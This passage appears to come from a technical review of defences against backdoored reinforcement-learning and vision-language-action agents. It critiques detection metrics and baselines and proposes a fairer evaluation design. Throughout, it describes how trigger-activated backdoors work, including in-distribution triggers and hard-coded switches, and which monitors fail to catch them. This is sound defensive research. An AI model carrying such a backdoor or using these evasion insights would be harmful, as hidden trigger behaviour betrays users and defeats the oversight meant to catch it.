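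It is unclear which data the smoothed histogram uses at run time, but the algorithm appears to build it from the run under test, although its cut-off comes from clean runs. If the trigger was present for most of the run, triggered steps would then be common and benign steps rare. The average drift score could still raise the alarm, but the second number would be misleading. An evaluator should fit the histogram to clean runs only, or test both versions.

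For two-player games, Yu and colleagues add a third number, which tracks how abruptly the rarity of the drift changes between steps. It makes a large difference:

| Game | True positive rate without it | True positive rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

These rates are for a false positive rate of 1%. The agents in these games send continuous motor commands, but the drift score requires a list of actions with a probability for each. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they turned the commands into such a list, so another team could not calculate the same scores. In their conclusion, they also describe continuous actions as future work, even though they report results for them.

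BehaviorGuard's AUROC exceeds 0.90 in all the Atari games, but it is also not directly comparable with PolicyGuard's, because BehaviorGuard's combined score covers a run of many steps and PolicyGuard's score covers a single step. Averaging over a run removes much of the noise, so the same underlying signal can produce a higher AUROC.

### Drift with and without a trigger

Yu and colleagues make two claims about drift. The first is that the agent's action probabilities change when the trigger activates the backdoor. This is plausible for most attacks, and the detection tests, which compare clean runs with triggered ones, support it.

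The other claim is that a backdoored agent drifts even when no trigger is present, because it "must bias its action probabilities" for the backdoor to work. If this were true, a defender could find the backdoor before the attacker used it. Yu and colleagues show distributions of drift scores in which the backdoored policies' scores are more spread out than the clean policies' scores in Breakout and more concentrated in Sumo. But they do not report how often BehaviorGuard identifies a backdoored agent from runs without a trigger.

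There is no general reason why a backdoor must cause such drift. A network that has learned two conflicting tasks may well show traces of both, but the idealised SleeperNets attack leaves the best behaviour in ordinary states unchanged. Two clean agents can also differ from each other. If one Pong agent prefers "left" and another prefers "fire and left", comparing them would show strong drift, even though both actions move the paddle the same way.

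A hard-coded agent should be even less likely to drift before its switch turns on, because until then the clean policy produces every action, with the same probabilities as if the switch did not exist. BehaviorGuard could therefore detect only the change after activation, and only if the program exposes the fail policy's probabilities. The paper includes no hard-coded agents.

To test the claim, an evaluator could train perhaps 20 clean and 20 backdoored agents for the same game, using different random seeds, and then run them all without the trigger. A few more clean agents would supply the averages. If the backdoored agents drift no more than the 20 clean ones, the claim is false for that attack. To check the test itself, the evaluator could add copies of the clean agents with hard-coded backdoors, since each copy must score exactly the same as the clean agent inside it when both play the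 same games.

### Correcting the agent's actions

PolicyGuard only raises an alarm, and Guo and Huang suggest following it with a safe default action. BehaviorGuard includes a correction step. Yu and colleagues record the most common action at each time step across clean runs. At run time, they count a step as drifting if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from clean steps. After five drifting steps in a row, they replace the agent's action with the recorded one with probability 0.5 at each step until the drift stops.

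The agent can do damage in the four steps before the correction starts. If an Atari agent needs seven harmful steps in a row to fail, as Guo and Huang estimate, the correction has a chance to replace the fifth, sixth and seventh. The probability that it replaces none of them is $0.5^3$, or one in eight. This assumes that every harmful step counts as drifting, but the two-action Pong example shows that some may not.

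The recorded action depends on the time step, not the state. At step 137, BehaviorGuard plays whatever action the agent most often played at step 137 in clean runs, regardless of where the ball is now. This might work in a game that unfolds in nearly the same way each time, but the recorded action seems unlikely to be a good one in a game with random starts or a changing opponent.

The reported scores are nevertheless very high. In Breakout, the corrected agent averaged 517.8 with the trigger present, while the same agent averaged 445.3 without a trigger or a defence. Yu and colleagues averaged over 1,000 games. If their standard deviations of about 120 describe the variation between those games, the 72-point difference is much larger than the roughly 11 points that chance would explain. They say "regularization effects" can make a defended agent outperform an undefended one, but it is unclear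 what would be regularised, because BehaviorGuard does not retrain the agent.

Two controls could help explain the result. The evaluator can play the recorded actions without the agent, and can replace the same number of actions at random. If either control also scores around 500, we can learn little about drift detection from the improvement.

Plan2Cleanse also has a run-time stage. It watches for opponent moves that resemble the triggers it found before deployment, and when it detects one, it simulates several continuations of the game and picks the agent's best next action. In Run to Goal with humanoids, Chen and colleagues report that this raised the triggered agent's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, higher than the 47.0% for a benign agent. Planning ahead seems to have made the agent stronger in general, so a fair control would give the benign agent the same planner. With ants, Plan2Cleanse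 reached 31.3%, below the 40.3% for PolicyCleanse's retrained agent. The planner also does nothing if the earlier search missed the trigger, so a strict hard-coded trigger could pass both stages.

### Provable Defense and BIRD

Two older methods often appear as baselines in tests of repair. To build its filter, Provable Defense collects clean states and uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary. It then keeps only the part of each new observation that lies along those directions:

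$$s'=UU^{\top}s$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions, and $s'$ is the filtered observation. A patch in a corner that is always black in clean play has almost no component along these directions, so the filter removes it, but a trigger that resembles normal play remains. Bentham's Gaze's *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* describes a test of a "safe subspace" defence that closely matches this description. The defence removed a grey 3×3 patch in Breakout but not a missing tile in the wall, which also occurs in ordinary games. The researchers' own detector recognised a similarly natural trigger in a lava game with an F1 score above 93% (F1 combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct). However, it reads the activity of 256 neurons, so it is not a black-box defence.

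BIRD uses the value network to search for a trigger, favouring small, compact changes. It then adds the candidate to every observation and classifies the agent as backdoored if the agent loses at least 90% of the largest possible reward difference. To repair the agent, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the candidate and retrains the network, while keeping its behaviour on clean states close to the original.

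The scores of these two baselines differ greatly between papers. All three rows below are for Breakout with a patch trigger, and the defended scores are for Provable Defense:

| Paper | Clean | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, defended | Share of clean score | Share of lost score recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Cleanse | 22.93 | 16.25 | 21.46 | 94% | 78% |
| BehaviorGuard | 445.3 | 33.1 | 220.7 | 50% | 46% |
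| BIRD | 298 | 8 | 140 | 47% | 46% |

The attack in the Plan2Cleanse test was much milder. The undefended agent kept 71% of its clean score, compared with 7% in the BehaviorGuard paper and 3% in the BIRD paper, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored fairly well. The last column corrects for this by showing how much of the damage each defence undid, which shrinks the gap from 44 percentage points to 32.

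Game length may explain part of the rest. For Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues stopped each Breakout game after 550 steps. In the BIRD paper, the filter reduced the score from 298 to 142 even without a trigger. Chen and colleagues suspect that it distorts clean states. Small distortions have more time to cause a mistake in a long game, so stopping after 550 steps could hide most of the damage. An evaluator could check this by running the same defended agent with and without the limit.

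The tests also differed in trigger frequency and type of attack. The BIRD test showed the trigger at every step, while the Plan2Cleanse test used a poisoning rate of 0.20 for Breakout. The Plan2Cleanse paper used SleeperNets, the BIRD paper used untargeted TrojDRL, and the BehaviorGuard paper used strongly targeted TrojDRL.

### Agreement that may not be independent

The BehaviorGuard and BIRD papers appear to confirm each other, but their agreement is suspiciously close. In the BIRD paper, Provable Defense recovered 132 of the 290 points that the trigger had cost the agent. Applying this fraction to the agent in the BehaviorGuard paper gives

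$$33.1+\frac{132}{290}\times(445.3-33.1)=220.7$$

which is exactly the score that Yu and colleagues report. The same calculation gives their triggered scores for Provable Defense in Space Invaders and Seaquest to within 0.1. It also gives all eight of their triggered scores for BIRD to within 0.1, across Atari, MuJoCo and cooperative games.

Separate experiments with different agents and a different attack would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Yu and colleagues most likely took the results from the BIRD paper and rescaled them to their own agents' scores, though they do not describe doing so and there may be another explanation. Until they explain the pattern, the two papers are best treated as a single measurement of Provable Defense and of BIRD. Rescaling assumes that a defence undoes the same fraction of the damage from every attack, which the Plan2Cleanse results contradict.

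In the Plan2Cleanse comparison, Provable Defense and BIRD each have exactly the same mean and standard deviation with and without the trigger, in both Pong and Breakout. This could happen for Provable Defense if the filter removed the patch completely and both tests used the same random seeds. Identical scores are harder to explain for BIRD, which doesn't filter the patch, so its retrained network still receives different inputs in the two tests. Publishing the score of each game would show whether the results really were identical.

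Reports conflict on whether other teams can get SHINE to work. When testing Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues used SHINE's official code, tried different settings and exchanged emails with its first author, but could not reach the published performance in Atari, so they left it out of their comparison. Yu and colleagues report SHINE as the best defence in triggered Breakout, with a score of 570.9. Guo and Huang also report good results, but they tested how well a modified SHINE detects triggered steps, not how well it repairs an agent, so their result cannot confirm the repair scores that Chen and colleagues failed to reproduce.

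### Running another team's defence

A baseline defence can score poorly because it is weak or because the evaluator has not got it to work. To tell these apart, the evaluator should start with the official code, reproduce at least one result from the original paper using the original attack, and report that result next to the new one. If the attempt fails, the evaluator should report the failure, as Chen and colleagues did for SHINE, and not present the low score as a measurement of the defence. The evaluator should also label any result that was copied from another paper or rescaled.

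The evaluator should try the same number of settings for every defence, choose among them on agents separate from those used in the test, and then keep the choice fixed. BehaviorGuard has a setting that determines how rare a drift score must be to count as unusual, and Yu and colleagues list results for four values of it. In every Atari game, the score in their main comparison equals the best of the four, although the best value is 0.97 for Breakout and 0.95 for the other games. The effect is small here, since using 0.95 for Breakout would lower its score only from 517.8 to 508.9. But choosing the best setting after seeing the test results favours the new method unless the baselines get the same treatment.

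The amount of clean data can also differ between defences. When Yu and colleagues compared running times, they used 10,000 episodes to prepare SHINE, 1,000 each for BIRD and BehaviorGuard, and 10 for Provable Defense. These numbers may follow each method's usual procedure, but Provable Defense's guarantee improves with more clean data, so a fair test would also try it with 1,000 episodes.

In the same comparison, playing 1,000 episodes took 13.75 minutes without a defence, 16.22 minutes with BehaviorGuard (about 18% longer) and 77 minutes with Provable Defense (more than five times as long). Guo and Huang found that PolicyGuard's delay was about 9% shorter than SHINE's and slightly longer than those of STRIP and SCALE-UP. But a user needs to know whether the monitor finishes before the agent has to act. For a controller in a mobile-phone network, Chen and colleagues report that Plan2Cleanse's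 planner took 26.1 milliseconds on average, and they name the processor and graphics card used. They consider this well within the network's limit, but that limit ranges from 10 milliseconds to one second depending on the task, so the planner would be too slow for the fastest tasks.

Occasional steps can also take much longer than the average. The evaluator should measure every defence on the same machine and report the time taken by the slowest 1% of steps along with the average. The evaluator should also report how many harmful steps the agent takes before the alarm, because a monitor that takes one millisecond per step but raises the alarm only after ten bad moves may still be too late.

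## Choosing test cases, controls and measures

Guo and Huang designed their test of PolicyGuard to reflect how few steps a run-time monitor has in which to raise an alarm. The test set contains 10,000 state-action pairs, half from benign play and half from the first four steps after the trigger activates the backdoor. Failure typically took at least seven harmful steps in Atari games and ten in MuJoCo, so an alarm on the fourth would leave at least three steps to react in Atari and six in MuJoCo.

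### What the 10,000 pairs can show

The test set measures how well a score separates early backdoored steps from benign ones. Flagging a humanoid that is already lying on the ground does not count towards a detector's result.

But each pair counts separately, so the results do not show how many attacks would cause an alarm in time. Against Q-Inception in Pong, PolicyGuard flagged 75.3% of the backdoored steps. That figure is compatible with catching 75.3% of attacks by the fourth step, if PolicyGuard always flagged or missed all four steps of an attack together, or with catching $1-0.247^4$, or 99.6%, if its errors on the four steps were independent.

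Seven steps is also closer to a minimum than an average. TrojDRL's agents in Breakout took 20 to 26 triggered steps on average to lose a life. In Pong, moving the wrong way does little damage while the ball is travelling away, but it can lose the agent a point when the ball is about to arrive. The evaluator should record when each attacked game goes wrong instead of assuming one deadline for all.

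The trigger schedule may have made the test easier than it looks. The trigger starts with probability 0.2 at each step, so a patch appears at step 5 on average, and about 98% of the backdoored pairs come from the first 20 steps of a game. Guo and Huang do not report when the benign pairs occurred. If they drew the benign pairs evenly from 200-step games, only 10% would come from the first 20 steps. A score based only on the step number, with earlier steps scoring higher, would then have an AUROC of about 0.97, higher than any in their main comparison. This matters for PolicyGuard because its borrowed endings may make its score change with time. It is another reason to compare backdoored and benign steps from the same point in the game.

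It is also unclear which agents the benign pairs came from. Guo and Huang downloaded ready-made benign agents, built the corresponding backdoored ones, and sampled pairs from both. If every benign pair came from a clean agent and every backdoored pair from a triggered one, the agent, the trigger and the action all differ between benign and backdoored pairs. A detector could score well by detecting any one of these differences.

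### Crossing the agent with the trigger

To find out what a detector reacts to, the evaluator can run clean and backdoored agents both with and without the trigger, from the same starting positions. Two further tests help. In one, the fail policy plays without any trigger. In the other, a clean agent meets something unusual but harmless. The table shows how three imaginary detectors would respond, each of which can notice only one thing:

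| Test | Notices the trigger's appearance | Notices harmful actions | Notices an unfamiliar playing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean agent, no trigger | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Clean agent, trigger | Alarm | Silent | Silent |
| Backdoored agent, no trigger | Silent | Silent | Alarm |
| Backdoored agent, trigger | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Fail policy, no trigger | Silent | Alarm | Alarm |
| Clean agent, harmless oddity | Often an alarm | Silent | Silent |

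All three would get a perfect AUROC in a test that compared only clean agents without the trigger and backdoored agents with it.

Real detectors mix these reactions, and the crossed design gives a rough idea of the proportions. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of steps when a clean agent plays normally and 55% when the same agent plays with a patch on the screen. For a backdoored agent, it flags 12% without the patch and 75% with it. The patch adds 45 percentage points for the clean agent and 63 for the backdoored one. Only the difference, 18 points, comes from the way the backdoored agent responds to the patch. (The subtraction is approximate because no rate can exceed 100%.)

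A monitor that notices the patch can be useful, since an owner may want to know that somebody is tampering with the camera. But it will also react to dirt on the lens and miss a trigger that looks ordinary. The evaluator should decide before the test whether an alarm counts as false when a clean agent sees the trigger.

When the trigger is an opponent's moves, the clean agent has to face exactly the same recorded moves, because they affect how a clean agent plays too. If the opponent stands still, for example, a clean runner may run straight past. That is unusual but correct, and PolicyGuard could treat both the state and the action as unfamiliar.

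Ashcraft and colleagues also ran their clean agents in triggered games. In Colorful Memory, 2% to 5% of these games counted as showing the backdoor behaviour, and in the wheeled-robot task 3% to 4% did. In the harder lava game the figure was 23% to 25%, although clean agents reached the goal in almost every ordinary game. This is probably because an agent sees only part of the grid and can reach the goal without seeing the trigger, in which case Ashcraft and colleagues counted normal behaviour as correct. The baseline for their backdoored agents' 93% success rate in this game is therefore about 24%.

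A detector test can go wrong if the evaluator labels steps as triggered just because the trigger is somewhere in the game. It is better to record at every step whether the trigger is in the agent's observation, whether the backdoor is active, and whether the chosen action differs from what the matched clean policy would do. A hard-coded agent's program can log whether the backdoor is active, but for a learned agent the evaluator has to infer this from the actions.

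The last of these labels matters because a triggered action is not always a bad one. If the attacker's target action is "left" and a clean agent would have moved left anyway on 30% of the triggered steps, a detector that judges only the current action cannot distinguish those steps from benign ones. As with unreliable triggers, this limits the AUROC, here to about $0.7+0.3\times0.5=0.85$. A score near 0.85 could therefore mean either that the detector is mediocre or that it is excellent but the labels are imperfect.

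### Harmful play without a trigger, and harmless oddities

The fail-policy test is easy to run on a matched hard-coded agent, because the evaluator can switch on the fail policy without showing the trigger patch. For a learned agent, the evaluator can run the fail policy that served as its teacher. If a monitor raises an alarm when the patch is present but not when the fail policy loses a game without it, the monitor was detecting the patch.

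The harmless oddities should resemble the trigger without activating the backdoor. For a patch attack, the evaluator can use a different patch, or the same patch in another corner, after checking that neither activates the backdoor. When the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's moves, suitable cases include an opponent with an unfamiliar style and one that is badly trained. Yu and colleagues note that interaction between agents produces a lot of benign variation, so testing against one standard opponent will probably underestimate false alarms. The evaluator can also use a clean agent from an early stage of training. This agent plays badly without any backdoor, so a monitor that cannot distinguish it from a triggered agent is detecting poor play in general.

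Clean agents can also have weaknesses that nobody planted. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls these "natural trojans". For example, a network may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and someone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a trigger. The evaluator should check the clean agent's score in each unusual situation before counting an alarm as false. If the score collapsed, the alarm correctly detected a failure, even though the agent had no backdoor.

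### Triggers that belong to the game

A patch of random pixels never appears in normal play, so a detector can spot it without learning anything about the agent. An in-distribution trigger is one that could occur naturally in the game, such as five lava squares forming a cross. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) introduced such triggers to reinforcement learning, with the hypothesis that they would be harder to detect. Like triggers based on an opponent's moves, they do not require the attacker to control the agent's sensor data.

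In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested Provable Defense, which filters observations, against a Breakout backdoor triggered by a missing tile. The gap looked like part of an ordinary game, although Breakout's mechanics would not produce that particular one. The filter did not stop the backdoor. More clean samples did not help, and changing the number of directions the filter kept made little difference.

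Whether a trigger is in-distribution can depend on how many observations the detector considers together. In Ashcraft and colleagues' wheeled-robot task, the trigger is two blocks that stay at fixed angles beside the robot. The blocks wander at random, so they could be in those positions at any one moment but would hardly ever stay there as the robot moved. The trigger is therefore in-distribution for a detector that looks at one observation at a time, but not for one with memory, such as PolicyGuard. A test of PolicyGuard needs a trigger that is plausible as a sequence of observations.

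Triggers can also appear by chance in the clean data. One version of Colorful Memory uses the colours of three wall squares as its trigger, which have $6^3=216$ possible patterns. If a defender collected 20,000 clean games, as PolicyGuard does, the trigger would appear in about 93 of them. The defence would learn some backdoored behaviour as normal, and the evaluator would label those games as benign. With the nine-square trigger, the expected number is only 0.002. An evaluator who knows the trigger can count and report these games, but should leave them in the clean data because a real defender could not remove them.

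Vyas argues in his thesis that in-distribution triggers can bypass defences based on external observations, so he monitors the agent's neurons instead. His argument is convincing for a filter that checks only the image, but less clearly so for a monitor that also checks the actions, because the triggered agent still does something harmful. An in-distribution trigger is a good test of such a monitor because it leaves little to detect except the agent's behaviour. Guo and Huang used patches of random pixels and random motor commands, so their scores do not show how PolicyGuard would perform against in-distribution triggers.

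The neuron-based detector also needs the crossed design. Vyas and colleagues compared a backdoored agent's neuron activity when it saw the cross of lava and when it saw the goal, but they do not report how a clean agent's neurons respond to the same cross. An unusual arrangement of lava might change the activity of any network, in which case the detector would partly be detecting the cross rather than the backdoor.

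### Why a good AUROC is not enough

The AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If a share $\pi$ of all steps is backdoored, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

PolicyGuard's result against Q-Inception in Pong was an AUROC of 0.843, with a recall of 0.753 and a false positive rate of 0.101. (The figures for Breakout were similar, at 0.864, 0.796 and 0.097.) The same performance in Pong leads to very different alarms, depending on how often the attacker strikes:

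| Share of steps that are backdoored | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in the test set | 88% |
| 1 in 10 | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% |

The last row corresponds to one four-step attack in 20 games of 200 steps. The monitor would flag about three of the four backdoored steps and about 404 benign ones. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.075%, less than a hundredth of the measured rate. Guo and Huang do not report the recall at that rate, and the AUROC does not determine it.

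F1, the measure that Vyas and colleagues use, also depends on the share of episodes that contain the trigger. Their best detector caught 92% of triggered episodes and flagged 3% of clean ones, which gives an F1 of 0.94 when half the episodes contain the trigger. If only one in a hundred did, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.38.

A good AUROC also does not guarantee that the defender can find a good threshold. *TMT* (2026) presents a run-time detector for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It includes tests of ten other detectors, with thresholds based on clean runs. In one of the attacks, called GoBA, a physical object makes the robot pursue a different goal. These are some of the results for GoBA, with DUP-MS (originally for language models) and LogpZO (originally for predicting robot failures):

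| Detector and setting | AUROC | Triggered runs flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, simulated, familiar tasks | 0.949 | 80.4% | 3.0% |
| STRIP, simulated, new tasks | 0.940 | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| DUP-MS, real robot, new tasks | 1.000 | 100% | 66.7% |
| LogpZO, real robot, new tasks | 1.000 | 66.7% | 0.0% |

STRIP's AUROC hardly changed between familiar and new tasks, but its detection rate fell from 80% to 4%. DUP-MS and LogpZO each ranked every triggered run above every benign one, so the right threshold would have separated them perfectly. But the defender's clean runs came from other tasks, so the threshold based on them was too low for DUP-MS and too high for LogpZO.

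### Measuring whole episodes

A user cares about games or journeys rather than single steps, so the main measures should describe whole episodes:

- **Detection before harm** is the share of attacked episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm after the trigger appears and before the agent fails.
- **Delay** is the number of steps from the trigger's appearance to the first alarm after it.
- **False alarms** need two numbers, the average per benign episode and the share of benign episodes with at least one.
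- **Return** is the agent's total reward, which the evaluator measures with and without the defence, in both attacked and benign episodes.

The rate of detection before harm needs to be compared with chance, because a monitor that flagged 10.1% of steps at random would raise at least one alarm within seven steps 53% of the time. The evaluator can measure the actual chance level by picking a moment in each untriggered episode, treating it as if the trigger had appeared there, and counting alarms in the steps that follow.

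The 53% figure is calculated as if alarms on different steps were independent, but neighbouring steps look alike, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. A defender could try to reduce false alarms by reacting only when three of the last four steps are suspicious. With PolicyGuard's rates in Pong and independent errors, this rule would raise an alarm on 0.4% of benign four-step groups and catch 74% of attacks by the fourth step. If false alarms usually last several steps, the rule removes far fewer of them. Only a test on complete episodes can show how well it works.

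*TMT* reports results by run, including the detection delay and the share of benign runs with any alarm. This is closer to what a user needs than step-level AUROC, but *TMT* counts a triggered run as detected if an alarm occurs at any time, even before the trigger appears. Against DropVLA, an attack that makes the robot open its gripper, the detector TrustVLA raised no alarms after the trigger, yet 0.4% of the triggered runs count as detected because of false alarms before it.

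The average delay also leaves out every run that the detector missed. STRIP's average delay on new GoBA tasks was 14 queries (requests to the policy for its next movements), but this covers only the 4% of runs that it caught. Deep SVDD, a general anomaly detector, had an average delay of zero, but it flagged 42.86% of both triggered and benign runs. This is three-sevenths, and there were seven new tasks, so the detector probably raised an alarm at the start of every run in three of them, with or without a trigger. The evaluator can instead report the share of all attacked episodes, including those the detector missed, in which the first alarm after the trigger came within one, two, four and seven steps.

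TMT's own detector flagged 83.4% of triggered runs and 8.6% of benign runs on the new GoBA tasks. Its average delay on triggered runs was 0.28 queries. These figures are not comparable with PolicyGuard's, because the detector reads the policy's internal representations, which requires much more than black-box access. Each query also returns several movements, so a delay of one query could mean eight harmful movements if the policy planned eight at a time.

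To measure the return, the evaluator has to decide what happens after an alarm. A test could pair every monitor with the same response, such as a safe default action for the next ten steps. PolicyGuard raises about 20 false alarms per benign game of Pong, so this response would replace a large part of the agent's play, and the drop in return would show how much harm the false alarms do. The evaluator should measure detection and delay in separate runs, where the monitor records its alarms without interfering. Otherwise each intervention changes the rest of the game, and the monitors are no longer tested on the same situations.

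### Setting thresholds and splitting the data

A real defender has no examples of the attack, so they must set the threshold from clean data alone. A simple method is to play some clean episodes, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it. If the threshold equals the largest maximum from 99 clean episodes, a new clean episode of the same kind has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. TMT uses a similar rule for one of its two scores, setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the maxima plus a margin based on their spread.

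Working with maxima shows how strict a monitor has to be at each step. If the defender accepts an alarm in 5% of benign 200-step games and errors are independent across steps, the false positive rate per step can be only 0.026%. The rule also assumes that future episodes resemble the clean ones used to set the threshold. In the GoBA test, TMT raised false alarms in 0.6% of benign runs on familiar tasks but 8.6% on new tasks. The evaluator should therefore leave some benign situations out when setting the threshold and test the monitor on them separately.

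A defence can also depend on information about the attack in less obvious ways. Vyas and colleagues fitted their detectors on 10,000 clean episodes, but they tried nine detectors with 80 thresholds each and highlighted the best result. Choosing the best of these 720 combinations requires knowing which episodes contained the trigger. TMT needs an attack to have already happened, though no human has to label the run. One part of the detector monitors a single step between two layers of the network, and it selects that step after another part has flagged a suspicious run and further statistical checks have confirmed it. On the new GoBA tasks, the part that depends on this choice caught 83.4% of triggered runs and the other part caught 0.6%. An evaluator should therefore list the earlier attack among the defender's permissions.

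Nearly identical cases should also not appear in both the fitting and test data. Neighbouring Pong frames differ by a few pixels, so if one is used for fitting and the other for testing, a detector can succeed by remembering the game. Each episode should therefore go entirely into one set. A detector can also learn the characteristics of particular networks, so its settings should be chosen on agents separate from those in the test, with different triggers. A defence that fits a model to each suspect agent can still use that agent's clean episodes. The TrojAI evaluators went further and withheld their test data from the competing teams, so the teams could not adjust their detectors to it.

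### Counting agents instead of steps

A test with thousands of steps may contain very little independent evidence. Guo and Huang's 5,000 backdoored pairs could come from as few as 1,250 attacks, with four steps from each, and those attacks could come from a handful of agents. They trained three backdoored models for each setting in their test of patch sizes, but they do not report how many agents the main comparison includes or give intervals for its scores.

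Suppose a monitor's recall on five independently trained agents is 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%, an average of 75%. Treating 5,000 steps as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 76%, but that interval applies only to these five agents. To estimate recall on other agents trained the same way, an evaluator has to treat the five agents as the sample, which gives an interval from 48% to 100%. With this much variation, the evaluator would need about 20 agents to reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points.

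Vyas and colleagues trained one benign agent and one backdoored agent, so their 2,000 test episodes are weak evidence of how the method would perform on another network. Ashcraft and colleagues analysed about 120 clean and 120 backdoored agents in LavaWorld, but only 24 of each in Colorful Memory, where training took hundreds of millions of steps. Larger games will usually allow fewer agents, and it is then better to test ten agents for 100 episodes each than one agent for 1,000.

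When there are enough agents, the evaluator can calculate the interval with a bootstrap. The evaluator draws agents at random with replacement, draws episodes from each, recalculates the result, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. With only five agents, bootstrap intervals are too narrow, so the evaluator should report each agent's result. To compare two monitors, it is best to run both on the same agents and calculate the interval for the difference, since some agents are harder for every monitor. Each draw should keep a clean agent together with the backdoored versions built from it.

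Perfect results also need confidence intervals. In the real-robot test, TMT's detector raised no false alarms in what appear to be 60 benign runs. Even if those runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%. The runs also covered only one robot and two tasks.

### A template for the results

The evaluator can fill in one table like this for each defence, game and implementation of the backdoor:

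| Test | Episodes with an alarm | Alarms per episode | Alarm before harm | Return, defence off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean agent, no trigger | x% | n | – | a / b |
| Clean agent, trigger | x% | n | – | a / b |
| Clean agent, harmless oddity | x% | n | – | a / b |
| Backdoored agent, no trigger | x% | n | Chance level | a / b |
| Backdoored agent, unnatural trigger | x% | n | x%, and x% within 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps | a / b |
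| Backdoored agent, in-distribution trigger | x% | n | x%, and x% within 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps | a / b |
| Fail policy, no trigger | x% | n | x%, counted from its first action | a / b |

Each entry in the table needs an interval calculated across agents. The caption should give the number of agents and episodes, the defender's permissions, the data used to set the threshold, and the response to an alarm. A separate column can give the AUROC for comparison with earlier papers, alongside the recall at the chosen threshold and the share of alarms that would be correct if one step in a thousand were backdoored.

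## How results change when the backdoor is hard-coded

Guo and Huang ran the same set of defences against learned backdoors and against hard-coded versions of them. Theirs appears to be the only published comparison of this kind for reinforcement learning. In three Atari games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders), the trigger was a 3×3 patch of random pixels in a corner of the screen. In four MuJoCo games, it was a sequence of random motor commands from the opponent. The table gives the average AUROC across games:

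| Trigger | Defence | Learned | Hard-coded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | −0.418 |
| Pixels | SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | −0.365 |
| Pixels | Neural Cleanse (learned), B3D (hard-coded) | 0.714 | 0.500 | −0.214 |
| Pixels | SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | +0.007 |
| Pixels | PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | +0.012 |
| Opponent | PolicyCleanse | 0.718 | 0.503 | −0.215 |
| Opponent | SHINE | 0.796 | 0.810 | +0.014 |
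| Opponent | PolicyGuard | 0.859 | 0.878 | +0.019 |

STRIP, SCALE-UP, B3D and PolicyCleanse did no better than guessing against the hard-coded backdoors. SHINE and PolicyGuard scored slightly higher than they had against the learned ones.

### Scores for individual games

The averages hide several differences between games. The last column shows the best score among the remaining defences:

| Game | PolicyGuard, learned | PolicyGuard, hard-coded | SHINE, learned | SHINE, hard-coded | Best other defence, learned |
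|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.811 | 0.817 | STRIP, 0.879 |
| Breakout | 0.869 | 0.878 | 0.817 | 0.821 | STRIP, 0.904 |
| Space Invaders | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.829 | 0.841 | STRIP, 0.917 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.766 | 0.827 | 0.781 | 0.803 | PolicyCleanse, 0.617 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.895 | 0.904 | 0.789 | 0.796 | PolicyCleanse, 0.759 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.896 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.816 | PolicyCleanse, 0.786 |
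| Sumo | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.816 | 0.826 | PolicyCleanse, 0.708 |

PolicyGuard has the highest score in all seven games against hard-coded backdoors, but in only three against learned ones, where STRIP beats it in every Atari game and SHINE beats it in the ants game. Guo and Huang claim that PolicyGuard performs best "in most cases". It does so in 10 of the 14 comparisons, but only because half of them use hard-coded backdoors.

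About four-fifths of PolicyGuard's rise on opponent triggers comes from Run to Goal with ants. Without that game, the average is 0.891 for learned backdoors and 0.895 for hard-coded ones. The table's score of 0.766 for the learned backdoor in the ant game also conflicts with the paper's test of trigger lengths, where the result is above 0.85. If the score were 0.85, the learned average would be 0.881, slightly above the hard-coded average.

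The scores have no confidence intervals. If each game's test set held 10,000 independent steps, chance alone could change the difference between two of PolicyGuard's scores by about 0.01. Five of its seven changes are smaller than that, and the real margin is probably wider because the steps are not independent. SHINE's scores rise in all seven games. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of that would be 1 in 128, so a small real increase is plausible.

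One possible reason is that a hard-coded trigger works every time, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the learned ants differed from the hard-coded ones only by ignoring their trigger in some games, both detectors' margins above 0.5 would shrink by the same percentage. Instead, PolicyGuard's margin is 19% smaller for the learned ants and SHINE's is 7% smaller.

An AUROC compares triggered steps with benign steps, so a change in either group could have caused the rise. The fail policy may play in a more obviously harmful way than a network trained to imitate it, or the clean policy may play more predictably than a network that has also learned to lose. An evaluator can test these explanations by scoring the learned agent's triggered steps against the hard-coded agent's benign steps, then doing the reverse.

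### Testing the published explanation

Guo and Huang argue that a hard-coded backdoor bypasses the learned parameters and involves no optimisation, so methods based on gradients or optimisation cannot recover the trigger.

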